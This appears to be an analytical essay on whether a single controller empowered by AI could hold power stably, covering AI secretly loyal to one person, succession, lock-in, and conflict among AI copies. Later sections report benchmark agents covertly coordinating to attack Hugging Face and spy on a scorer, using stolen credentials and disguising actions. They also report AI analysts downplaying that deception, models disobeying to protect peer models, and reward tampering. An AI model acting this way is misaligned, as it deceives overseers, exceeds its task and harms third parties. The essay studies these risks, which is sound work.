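In Hadshar's example of a loyal workforce, a head of state introduces AI into the government and the armed forces, and has developers train the systems to obey him personally rather than the law or the constitution. Many of the officials who might have resisted have already lost their jobs to these systems, and there may be no good way for an AI system to report wrongdoing. If he later cancels an election, much of the government will break the law on his behalf. Political scientists call this kind of takeover by a sitting leader an autocoup. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which compares leaders between 1945 and 2024, finds that those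 who extended their rule through an autocoup tended to last longer than those who came to power in a coup. This may be partly because autocoup leaders already controlled the state when they acted.

A secret loyalty can give power to someone outside the government. Suppose the head of an AI company instructs its systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which does the same to its successor. If the company has a large lead, it may become one of the few suppliers to the government and the armed forces. Years later, its head could order those systems to seize control. Hadshar adds that he might never need to seize control openly if the systems simply ignored some orders and followed others. A controller who depends on such systems depends on their supplier as on a general, but the supplier may be much harder to watch.

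Exclusive access matters because AI labour is easy to multiply. A billionaire who wants more human workers has to find willing people with the right skills, and large organisations are hard to coordinate. With AI, he can turn money into labour by running more copies, as long as he has the computing power. Hadshar therefore expects wealth and power to reinforce each other more strongly than they do now. She compares this to a company's workforce suddenly growing ten or a hundred times larger while its competitors' workforces stay the same size. If AI systems also speed up the building of better AI, whoever uses the newest ones first could gain a very large lead over everyone else, including others in the same government.

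AI could make a ruler safer or less safe. A ruler who needs fewer people has fewer possible traitors, but each of those who remain may be able to seize all of the ruler's power with little help. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler depends on 1,000 senior people, each with a 1% chance of attempting a coup in a given period. Each plotter has to recruit 20 others, and each recruit has a 90% chance of keeping the secret. A plot then stays secret with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The ruler can expect ten plots, about 1.2 of which reach the day of the coup undetected.

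Now suppose AI does almost all the work, so the ruler depends on only five people with access to its controls. A plotter needs two accomplices, and a plot stays secret with probability 0.9², or 81%. If each of the five still has a 1% chance of attempting a coup, the expected number of undetected plots falls to about 0.04. It would return to 1.2 only if each person's chance rose to 30%. That is a large increase, but a coup that is likely to work and wins control of the whole world is much more tempting than one that will probably fail and get the plotter executed.

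The ruler could require several people to approve any important command to the AI, and have independent teams inspect the AI for secret loyalties. Both measures would make it harder for one person to capture the AI, but the ruler would have to trust more people, and a group of inspectors could gain the power to block his orders. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* raises the separate worry that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it not to seize power for itself. That danger comes from AI systems with aims of their own.

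### Whether secure power ends the struggle

Herd claims that secure power with a loyal superintelligence frees a ruler from fear and greed. If so, it should also remove his motive for struggle. Past monarchs had to fear that they and the people they loved would be killed or tortured if they lost power. A ruler nobody could overthrow would not have to purge his court to stay alive, and he could make his subjects rich at almost no cost to himself.

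Research on dictatorships gives this some support. Shih traces their instability to the lack of a constitutional framework to limit what rivals can do to one another and what happens to the losers. He also notes that outcomes range from decades of stability to frequent purges and coups. If the consequences of losing drive people to desperate measures, they should behave better if losing became harmless or impossible.

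But Herd's argument applies only once the ruler is secure. Until then he has to compete with people who may be trying to get the same AI. Herd expects the leaders in such a race to sabotage other projects on the advice of their own AI. He concedes that the transition could be rough, though he expects it to be rougher if several contenders go on competing. His opponent in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, cousin_it, argues that competition can consume any amount of resources, because a ruler who refuses to spend them on it will lose to one who does. Helping ordinary people puts a ruler at a disadvantage, so he expects the rulers who care least about them to win. Herd replies that the period of intense competition would probably be short, since nobody can keep putting everything into weapons without ever using them. But even a short period of fighting could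 be very destructive.

Automation could provoke a coup. While a ruler is replacing his officers and officials with AI, he still needs them, but they can see that he soon won't. This is the same commitment problem between ruler and general, but with a deadline, because a general who expects machines to take over his army next year has his last chance to act this year. The risk of a coup may therefore be highest just before the ruler becomes secure.

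He also has to know that he is secure. If his AI might be secretly loyal to the engineer who trained it, he has as much reason for suspicion as Stalin had, even if it is in fact loyal to him. Good methods for inspecting AI systems would bring Herd's scenario much closer. Without them, a ruler might respond to a danger he can't see by removing anyone who could have caused it.

One participant in the debate points out that even people who are physically safe worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might want to shape the culture to protect his reputation. Herd agrees that social standing could remain a motive, but thinks it puts far less pressure on a ruler than the fear that his enemies will torture his family. Social standing would probably also be a weaker motive for violence, though courtiers could keep competing for the ruler's favour indefinitely.

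Herd prefers control by a small, cooperative group to control by one person because combining several people's wishes reduces the risk that a sadist decides everything. But he says the AI must be built so that no member could gain from a power struggle. It would have to refuse an order from one member or any majority to cut the others out, and be impossible for any faction to retrain. If the AI doesn't meet these conditions, the group is a contested autocracy in Svolik's sense, where the threat of a coup is the only protection against a member who wants more than his share. Hadshar thinks internal struggles could similarly shift power between factions inside organisations that run on AI.

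### How often rulers fall and how much it costs

Even if insiders removed every controller within a few years, the remaining loss could be small. Svolik counts how leaders fell, which is weak evidence of how much destruction their falls caused. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) cover every autocratic breakdown between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They record how each regime collapsed, for example through a coup, an uprising or an election, separately from how much violence came with the transition.

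The expected loss is the expected number of struggles multiplied by the average share of the future's value that each destroys. A hundred palace coups that each destroy a millionth of that value destroy about 0.01% of it. A single struggle that has a 5% chance of happening and would destroy half of that value has an expected loss of 2.5%, 250 times as much. For the long-term future, the rare struggle that escalates therefore matters much more than the usual coup.

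Plotters normally have good reason to limit the damage. They want to take over a working state, and quickly arresting the ruler leaves it intact. Khrushchev lost his office and lived on in retirement, while the Soviet Union carried on much as before. A coup that only half succeeds can be far worse. In Spain in July 1936, rebel officers won only part of the army and part of the country. The resulting civil war was so destructive because both sides had enough force to keep fighting, and it lasted almost three years.

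AI could make either a bloodless takeover or a long war more likely. If one person secretly makes every important AI system loyal to him, the struggle may be over before anyone fires a shot. If two factions each capture half of the systems, neither can count on the other's forces tiring, mutinying or deserting. A faction facing defeat could threaten to destroy data centres, cities or anything else the winner values, and carry out the threat if he refused to give way. Promising to spare the losers would reduce their incentive to do this, but only if they believed the promise, and the winner would soon be strong enough to break it.

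Even a coup that does little damage can lead to more coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders installed by coups have shorter tenures and face a higher risk of removal. Each new ruler may also want a different future from the last, but that is a change of aims, as when power passes at a ruler's death, and doesn't count as damage from fighting.

A ruler can also lose a great deal by preventing coups. Suppose he faces no rebellion but permanently devotes 1% of the world's resources to watching his own officials and maintaining rival security forces. He then loses a hundred times as much as he would have lost to the hundred minor palace coups. Promoting loyal incompetents and purging anyone with a following could lose him still more. A ruler who valued the future more than his own position might accept some risk of a coup instead, but few rulers who had fought their way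 to the top would be likely to do so.

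## Succession and changes in what the controller wants

Even a ruler who survives every plot will eventually die. In *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, Myron Rush of the RAND Corporation calls a succession crisis the one certain event in any personal dictatorship. He adds that the crisis "casts a long shadow before", because people start acting on it while the ruler is still alive.

A disputed succession under a world controller could do more harm than a palace coup, because it may leave several powers where there was one. Alexander the Great's generals broke up his empire after his death, and the grandsons of Charlemagne and Genghis Khan broke up their grandfathers' empires, as Jørgen Møller recounts in OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). If a singleton broke up this way, the world would be multipolar again, with all the losses that a single controller was meant to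 prevent.

### The crown-prince problem

A ruler who names an heir creates a rival. The heir inherits everything when the ruler dies, and his position helps him gather money and followers in the meantime, so he has both a motive and the means to seize power early. The political scientist John Herz named this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Elizabeth I of England told the Scottish ambassador that she refused to name a successor because her people always disliked the present government and looked to whoever was next.

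Naming no successor is also dangerous. An ageing ruler's supporters can't expect him to reward them after his death, and they don't know who will. Most would rather keep their positions under an agreed successor than fight for the throne, but they don't have one. Each knows that the winner may imprison or kill the losers, so the ambitious prepare early, and one of them may strike while the ruler is still alive.

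The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, eases both difficulties because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait. Suppose an heir cares only about how many years he will rule, and would be killed if a coup failed. If a son expects to live another 40 years and his father another 18, the son would rule for 22 years by waiting. A successful coup would give him 40, so he should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 22/40, or 55%. If the heir were instead the ruler's brother and expected to live another 22 years, he would rule for only four by waiting, so he would gain from any coup with more than about an 18% chance of success.

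### What happened to European monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with two other systems. In elective monarchies a small elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority the throne passed to the ruler's brothers in order of age before it reached the next generation. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

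| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Primogeniture spread gradually over these centuries, so the raw percentages could reflect politics becoming calmer in general. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used a survival model, which estimates the risk of deposition at each point in a reign, and allowed for trends over time. The risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. Once they also allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, it was 63% lower.

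Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture on their nobles. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this by looking at changes within each state over time, and still found a risk 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This rules out fixed differences between states as the explanation, but a state might have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were growing stronger. Their coding may also make primogeniture look somewhat safer than it was. They counted a new succession law only if a succession had followed it and the new monarch had lasted a year, which excluded laws that failed at the first attempt.

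Kokkonen and Sundell found some support for the idea that young heirs have time to wait. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as monarchs succeeded by sons. But Kokkonen and Sundell knew only who took over, not whom the ruler had intended. Since a coup helps decide who takes over, part of this gap may exist because depositions brought brothers to the throne, not because having a brother as heir made deposition more likely.

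Civil war matters more here than the fate of kings. In a later book, Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell studied 27 European monarchies and found fewer civil wars at succession under primogeniture, according to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*. But primogeniture regularly put children on the throne, which was a serious weakness. Henry III of England was nine when he became king in 1216, and his regent had to fight a civil war in which a French prince tried to take the crown. A world controller's heir would have no foreign princes to fear, but a child ruler would still give factions at court an opportunity.

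Murder was a common way to settle a succession. In *Killing Kings*, Eisner (2011) studied the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. Violence of all kinds, including accidents and battles, accounted for 22% of the deaths, and murder alone for 15%, or about ten murders per thousand years of rule. According to the University of Cambridge, Eisner puts this rate above the threshold for major combat among soldiers in a modern war. The most common type of murder put a rival on the throne. The rate fell from 11 murders per thousand years of rule in the eleventh century to 1.9 in the eighteenth. Eisner suggests that stronger legal rules about who should inherit made murder less useful.

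A named heir is dangerous to a ruler but can also shield him from other challengers, according to the game-theoretic study *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) finds that monarchs with more relatives were less likely to lose their thrones. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng, 2021) finds that transitions in modern African autocracies are more peaceful where the constitution makes the vice president the successor. Meng argues that a vice president has enough resources to deter other factions, whereas an heir with no power base can't. The same resources would help the vice president overthrow the president. *Last step to the throne* describes the resulting trade-off between an heir strong enough to take over smoothly and one too weak to seize power early.

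Elections avoid much of this, because losers can expect another chance. Møller considers them the best solution so far, and a singleton could hold them if it were a democratic republic. Elections depend on officials who will enforce a result against the incumbent. After the 2020 American election, courts, the Department of Justice and local officials resisted Donald Trump's attempt to overturn his defeat, though his supporters stormed the Capitol.

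### Rule without death

All these arrangements assume that rulers die. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could make that assumption false, and that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, it would be feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper doesn't claim that anyone will build one. It calls a feature of the future "locked in" once its possible outcomes have narrowed sharply and permanently. Each of the argument's several steps needs its own assumption.

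AI systems need not age, and if an institution kept copies in many places, no accident or assassin could destroy them all. Medicine might also stop ageing in human rulers. But preventing these deaths brings stability only if rulers usually lost power by dying. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both may be right, since most dictators lose power before old age can remove them, and the few who die in office leave successors free to change course.

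Abolishing death would also undo Tullock's solution. A son waits because his father will die, and if the father never dies, the son gains nothing by waiting. A ruler who expects to live forever may not need an heir, but he would be wise to have a replacement ready in case of an accident, who could rule only if one happened. The replacement might still be patient, because if he is also ageless, he would lose thousands of years of comfortable life in a failed coup.

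The next step is to preserve the ruler's aims. Written instructions are not detailed enough for this, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has discussed the intended values at length with the founders. Error correction would keep the record intact. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption before the next inspection, a majority vote among three copies has about a 0.03% chance of giving a wrong result, and a vote among five has about a 0.001% chance. These figures hold only if errors are independent. One earthquake can ruin every copy in a building, and a saboteur can attack all of them at once, so the copies have to be far apart and well guarded.

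A perfect record does not help if the AI systems acting on it have different goals. This is the alignment problem, which *AGI and Lock-in* says nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would only need to solve a simpler version. It would need AI of only about human ability, and because it could ban competing systems, it could take as long as it liked to inspect each of its own. Small differences in values might also be tolerable, because a founder who distrusts future generations could still prefer an AI that mostly shares his values. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve this version, but they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if people deploy AI widely before solving it.

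Even an aligned system has to keep learning, and learning could gradually change what it wants. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier state and put hard decisions to fresh copies of the original mind. Different copies could hear the arguments in different orders and then vote. This works against random drift, but identical minds may all find the same bad argument convincing. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests keeping such arguments away from them, if necessary by halting progress in philosophy or even in technology. A ruler who halted this progress might avoid conflict but lose most of what the future could have offered.

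The institution also has to withstand people who disagree with it. Its loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else, so it could assign one to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. All this assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, so the argument doesn't explain how it could gain that dominance peacefully.

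They consider the argument solid on preserving information and resisting opponents, but less certain on alignment and preventing drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Holden Karnofsky used the idea in a series of essays on why this century might be the most important. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists it among the series' weakest points and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

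Machines could carry out a fixed constitution indefinitely only if nobody with authority over them wanted to amend it, which is the most doubtful assumption. The founders would have that authority at first, and they would be unlikely to give it up on the first day, before they had a chance to discover their mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for this by describing institutions that resist every change except those made through an approved route, such as voting or moral reflection. It predicts that stability would grow in stages, as people become surer of what they want.

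But whoever controls the approved route for amending the constitution controls everything else. If five founders can amend it by majority vote, a faction that wins over a third founder gains control of the world, and machines that perfectly obey the constitution will enforce the result. Stable machinery makes winning that vote more valuable, because the next amendment could be the last. The founders could require unanimity, which protects each of them but lets any of them block a needed correction and demand concessions in return for consent. Removing the power to amend would end the contest, but it would make every error in the original text permanent.

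### Rulers who change and copies who disagree

A person who ruled for ten thousand years would not want the same things throughout. Physical condition, age, social pressure and new arguments all change people's goals, and a ruler with a digital mind could also edit that mind directly. The risk of violence comes from subordinates who have a reason to resist the ruler's new orders. If every subordinate accepted the orders, the change might be a disaster for the world but would cause no conflict.

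Suppose a ruler has promised his governors a large share of the world's wealth, then alters his own mind so that he cares more about the poor, and withdraws the promise. The governors can say, and may even believe, that the alteration went wrong or that a rival tampered with him, and that loyal servants must obey the man he used to be. Medieval lawyers separated the king's mortal body from an undying royal office, an idea that the historian Ernst Kantorowicz linked to primogeniture. This separation helped make successions smooth, because the office never fell vacant. It also helped rebels claim to be loyal, as when the English Parliament raised an army in the King's name in 1642 to fight Charles I.

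AI guards could have the same disagreement built into them. Suppose training taught one group to obey the ruler's current commands and another to carry out what he wanted when he took power. The two groups would behave identically as long as his goals stayed the same, so their designers might not notice the difference. If his goals changed greatly, one group would serve the new ones and the other the old ones, and both would be following their instructions correctly.

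*AGI and Lock-in* suggests ways to recognise drift. An older, less informed version of a mind could hear a faithful summary of what the newer version wants, and object if those wishes broke a rule it never wanted broken. A conclusion is also suspect if it depends on the order in which the mind heard the arguments. These are warning signs, but they don't settle which version should rule. A slaveholder who came to oppose slavery might horrify his younger self, and few people would want the younger man to have a veto. Giving a stored version the power to overrule the living ruler also creates another claimant, whom courtiers can support whenever the ruler disappoints them.

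Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a central authority interpret the ruler's aims for everyone, so that AI systems in different places don't acquire slightly different values and then fight. Such an authority would be worth capturing. They propose several interpreters, who would resolve their disagreements before anyone acted. This would probably prevent honest confusion, though an interpreter who stood to gain from a dispute could prolong it.

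Copying a ruler creates rivals more directly. He might make copies to govern in several places at once, or keep one as a backup. Brain copies could come into conflict because people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would want its own happiness. Two copies might agree on every law but each want to be in charge. They would be the same age, without even the nine- or ten-year gap typical between a ruler and his successor under agnatic seniority, and both would know the ruler's plans and secrets. A false report of his death could produce two rulers if his servants activated the backup and he then returned.

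This danger is easier to manage than most because the ruler can deal with it before he is copied. At that point he is one person who will have to live with either outcome, so he has good reason to choose a rule that both copies could tolerate, such as leaving authority with the original. The copies would also begin with almost no private information about each other, which removes one of the main obstacles to a settlement. They would still need guards to enforce the rule after one of them came to regret it. Copies who governed distant settlements would have more time to grow apart, and an AI ruler that designed its own replacement would face a similar problem over which version was rightful.

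### Small risks over long periods

For a single controller's rule to remain stable for millions of years, the risk of a violent transfer of power in any one century would need to be very low. If that risk is *p* in each century, and the centuries are independent, the chance of no violent transfer in *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per century, the chance of none in 10,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

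| Risk per century | None in 10,000 years | None in 1 million years | None in 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

If the risk per century falls a hundredfold, the same total risk takes a hundred times as long to build up. In the European data, dividing the share of monarchs deposed by the average reign gives about 0.7 depositions per century under primogeniture, 4 under election and 6 under agnatic seniority. A world ruler with a 1% risk per century would therefore be over seventy times as secure as the average throne under primogeniture.

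The long-run loss from violent transfers of power depends on whether the damage is permanent. Suppose such transfers happen once every 10,000 years on average. If each one destroys ten years' worth of the world's output but does no lasting harm, the loss is 0.1% of all output, however long civilization lasts. If each one instead permanently destroys 1% of the future's remaining potential, about 1% is gone after 10,000 years and 63% after a million. People can repair most of the damage from ordinary wars, but a break-up into rival powers or the destruction of something irreplaceable could be permanent.

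The risk of a violent transfer probably isn't constant, and if stability grows with time, assuming a constant risk is much too pessimistic. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a ruler who first invests in enough security for a few decades, then uses that time to secure the next few centuries. If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance that no violent transfer ever happens is about 98%. If the risk falls more slowly, to half of 1% in the second century, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the chance of none is about 91% over a million years and 85% over a billion. Most of the danger would then come early, while people were still designing the institutions and the ruler's position was still open to challenge.

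The European figures give this idea a little support, since the murder rate for monarchs fell by more than 80% between the eleventh and the eighteenth century. But that fall took 700 years, and it happened among many separate states that could copy one another and sometimes conquered those with worse rules. Under a world government, there would be no other states to copy or to conquer it.

Uncertainty about the risk also affects the chance of lasting peace. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a regime's design is sound and its risk is zero, and a 50% chance that its risk is 1% per century. The chance of a million years of peace is then about 50%, because a sound design has zero risk in every century. Applying the average risk of 0.5% to every century would wrongly put that chance near zero. After 10,000 years of peace, an observer should raise the probability that the design is sound from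 50% to 73%.

Risk could also rise over time, because a hidden flaw might become easier to exploit as people learn more about the system, and rulers who have never faced a revolt may neglect their defences. A calendar century may also be the wrong unit for measuring the risk. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could think much faster than people, which would speed up both invention and politics. If AI factions went through a century's worth of politics in a single year, a risk of 1% per century of politics would become 1% per calendar year. The chance of avoiding a violent transfer would then fall to 37% after a hundred years.

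## When the controller is an AI or governs through AI systems

The controller might be an AI system, or a human who has an AI system do nearly all the work. An AI controller would probably run as a huge number of copies, hand specialised work to other systems, and sometimes build a better version of itself. Each of these could leave parts of the controller with different aims.

### Copies that want the same thing

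Two copies of a program can share a goal in two senses. If the program aims to reduce disease, every copy ranks possible futures in the same order, so a copy in Lagos loses nothing when a new laboratory goes to a copy in Lima that can make better use of it. If the program instead aims to control as many laboratories as it can, each copy tries to get the laboratory for itself, even though the copies are just as alike. Hammond and colleagues call only the first kind of goal identical. The second is symmetric, like the goals of two athletes who want a prize that only one can win.

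Copies with identical goals avoid Fearon's main obstacles to a settlement because none gains by bluffing or breaking a promise. So if they can communicate, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it.

Copies of an AI model can still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model, extra training on different countries' driving rules, so that one learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

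Different information could cause worse trouble if one copy came to doubt that another still shared its goal. Suppose copy A orders copy B to shut down. If no one has tampered with A, obeying is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0.9, because refusing causes delay. If an intruder has tampered with A, obeying is worth 0 and refusing is worth 0.5. B should obey only if it puts the chance of tampering below one in six. If B refuses, A may conclude that someone has tampered with B, even if A itself is intact, and the two could fight even though they still want the same thing.

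Secure identification would help, and so would pooling memories often enough to keep the copies' beliefs similar. Copies light-years apart could not pool memories quickly.

### Copies that each want something for themselves

An AI might acquire goals about itself if training rewarded each copy for its own results. The copies would then have something to fight over, but they might cooperate anyway because they know they think alike.

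The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player facing an exact copy of itself may reason that the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating is better. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

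In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the game. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had happened by 60–80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Whether self-interested copies cooperate therefore depends on how the program they share reasons about copies.

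This kind of cooperation may also be easy to exploit. Two of the model families responded even to random similarity scores, so an impostor might win their cooperation by claiming to be like them.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain in large groups. Kundu and colleagues model players who each believe that any other player would copy a change of strategy with probability *b*. With *n* players, the shortfall from the best outcome available from identical choices is at most 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs. For two players and *b* = 95%, the maximum shortfall is 5%. For 100 players it is over 99%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Lowering it to about 9% would require *b* = 99.9%. These are worst cases, but cooperation was also much harder for the models in the experiments when there were more than two players.

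Copies that think alike can have trouble when they need to do different things. If two fires break out and each of two copies controls one fire engine, identical reasoning may send both engines to the same fire. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that in games between copies of one model, knowing they were copies helped the players choose the same action but made them worse at choosing different ones. A controller could solve the simplest cases by numbering its copies and giving each number a role.

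Cooperation between copies may also be little more than habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) placed language models in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared disaster. Several models correctly judged how the danger affected the value of contributing but didn't change how much they contributed. When scripted partners made every contribution a loss, every model still contributed something. A fixed habit of cooperating would keep copies at peace, but it would leave them open to exploitation by any faction that learned how.

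Some older results are less encouraging. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length contributed less to a common pool. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), two of three small models needed both repeated play and competition between groups to keep cooperating. A single world controller would have no rival group. But these games used artificial payoffs and outdated models, so they give little indication of how a far more capable system would treat its copies.

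### How a subordinate acquires a different goal

A controller might train smaller specialised systems for some tasks instead of using copies. These would take less computing power to run, and the controller could limit them to the information and powers they needed. But training rewards what a system does, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour.

A controller might train a system to run a city's water supply and reward it whenever the sensors report clean water. The system might learn to keep the water clean or just to keep the sensors reporting clean water. As long as the sensors work and the system can't tamper with them, both goals earn the same reward. If the goals lead to different actions in only one situation in a thousand, a test of 1,000 random situations has a 37% chance of including none where they differ. Over a million decisions, the system would face about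 a thousand such situations. Some situations, such as a real opportunity to take control, may be impossible to test safely.

Specialised systems could also compete. If the controller rewards one system for growing food and another for running factories, both will try to get more water and electricity. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even the best models prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. A controller could impose quotas, as governments do, but it would need accurate reports from the systems competing for the resource.

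### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through the names of directories they created in a shared software store. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to a single research model.

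Many of the agents had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to solve as instructed. They found another way to generate the correct answers but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they often knew this was outside their task. Like a water system that tampers with its sensors, they tried to look successful when they couldn't succeed as intended. The investigation did not cover how they came to behave this way, but an OpenAI researcher pointed out that their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

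The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. One issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients delegated parts of their work to others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and the information could save hundreds. The first agent appears to have agreed.

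Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding among the agents, which was probably easier to avoid because their interests mostly coincided. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The agent that first proposed a method of spying on the scorer later set up its own version, then deleted it minutes before submitting its work because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

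The agents also had disputes. They developed rules for claiming ownership of shared files and vetoing risky actions, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten a file it had asked others to leave alone, and set out to reverse the change. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators saw some coordination break down into conflicts, but these were over shared work rather than attempts by one faction to destroy another.

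Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI traced the first such messages to training runs in May. The company took the software store offline and rebuilt it in early July, but within days the agents had found another way to use it. OpenAI's report concludes that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

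Agents run by one organisation can therefore act together against its wishes, even when it has tried to keep them apart. A human ruler who governs through AI would face something closer to a mutiny than a civil war. But most of these agents were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they were trying to pass a test rather than take power. More mature systems might have refused to join. The incident is also poor evidence about whether AI systems would fight each other, because the agents had little to compete over, since a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them.

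### Why checking subordinates is hard

The investigation shows how hard it would be for a controller to check on its subordinates. The team had six days on site and about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators could read only a small part themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

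These analysts often took the side of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues caught no analyst lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also disguised actions in at least 7% of the records, though the investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, expects later investigations to be harder, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

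A controller could check some kinds of work that it could not do itself. A solved sudoku is easy to verify, and so is a fully detailed mathematical proof. Nobody can verify a fifty-year plan for the world's economy this way, because the plan may look excellent and contain a flaw that only its author understands. The more capable the subordinate is compared with the controller, the more of its work the controller cannot check.

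A controller could have its subordinates check each other, but this works only if they don't collude. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that using several different models could help. In its experiments, a secret alliance required both agents to agree, so a single model that refused blocked most of the alliances that other models wanted. But systems with different designs are also more likely to have different aims, so this protection against a united mutiny may lead to more conflict among them.

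### Trusting a successor

An AI controller would probably want to replace itself at some point, if only to govern better. It couldn't predict everything its successor would do, because if it could work out all those decisions in advance, it would have little need for a successor. A beginner at chess can predict that a champion will win without predicting the champion's moves, because the beginner knows the champion is trying to win. The controller would similarly have to base its trust in a successor on the successor's aims and the quality of its reasoning.

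Mathematical logic limits how far a system can prove that such trust is justified. Consider a controller that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that an action is safe. Suppose it builds a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor without checking each future action, the controller must prove that any action the axioms prove safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules out such a general proof, because a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. The controller could vouch for particular actions it had proved safe, but not for all the proofs its successor might later find. It could prove the reliability of a weaker set of axioms, but then each generation would have to reason from weaker axioms than the last.

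Real AI systems also act on evidence that falls short of proof. A controller could test a successor, study its design and decide that it was very probably trustworthy. Löb's theorem means that the controller couldn't remove all doubt just by reasoning more carefully about a mind like its own, but it doesn't imply that the controller's judgement would often be wrong.

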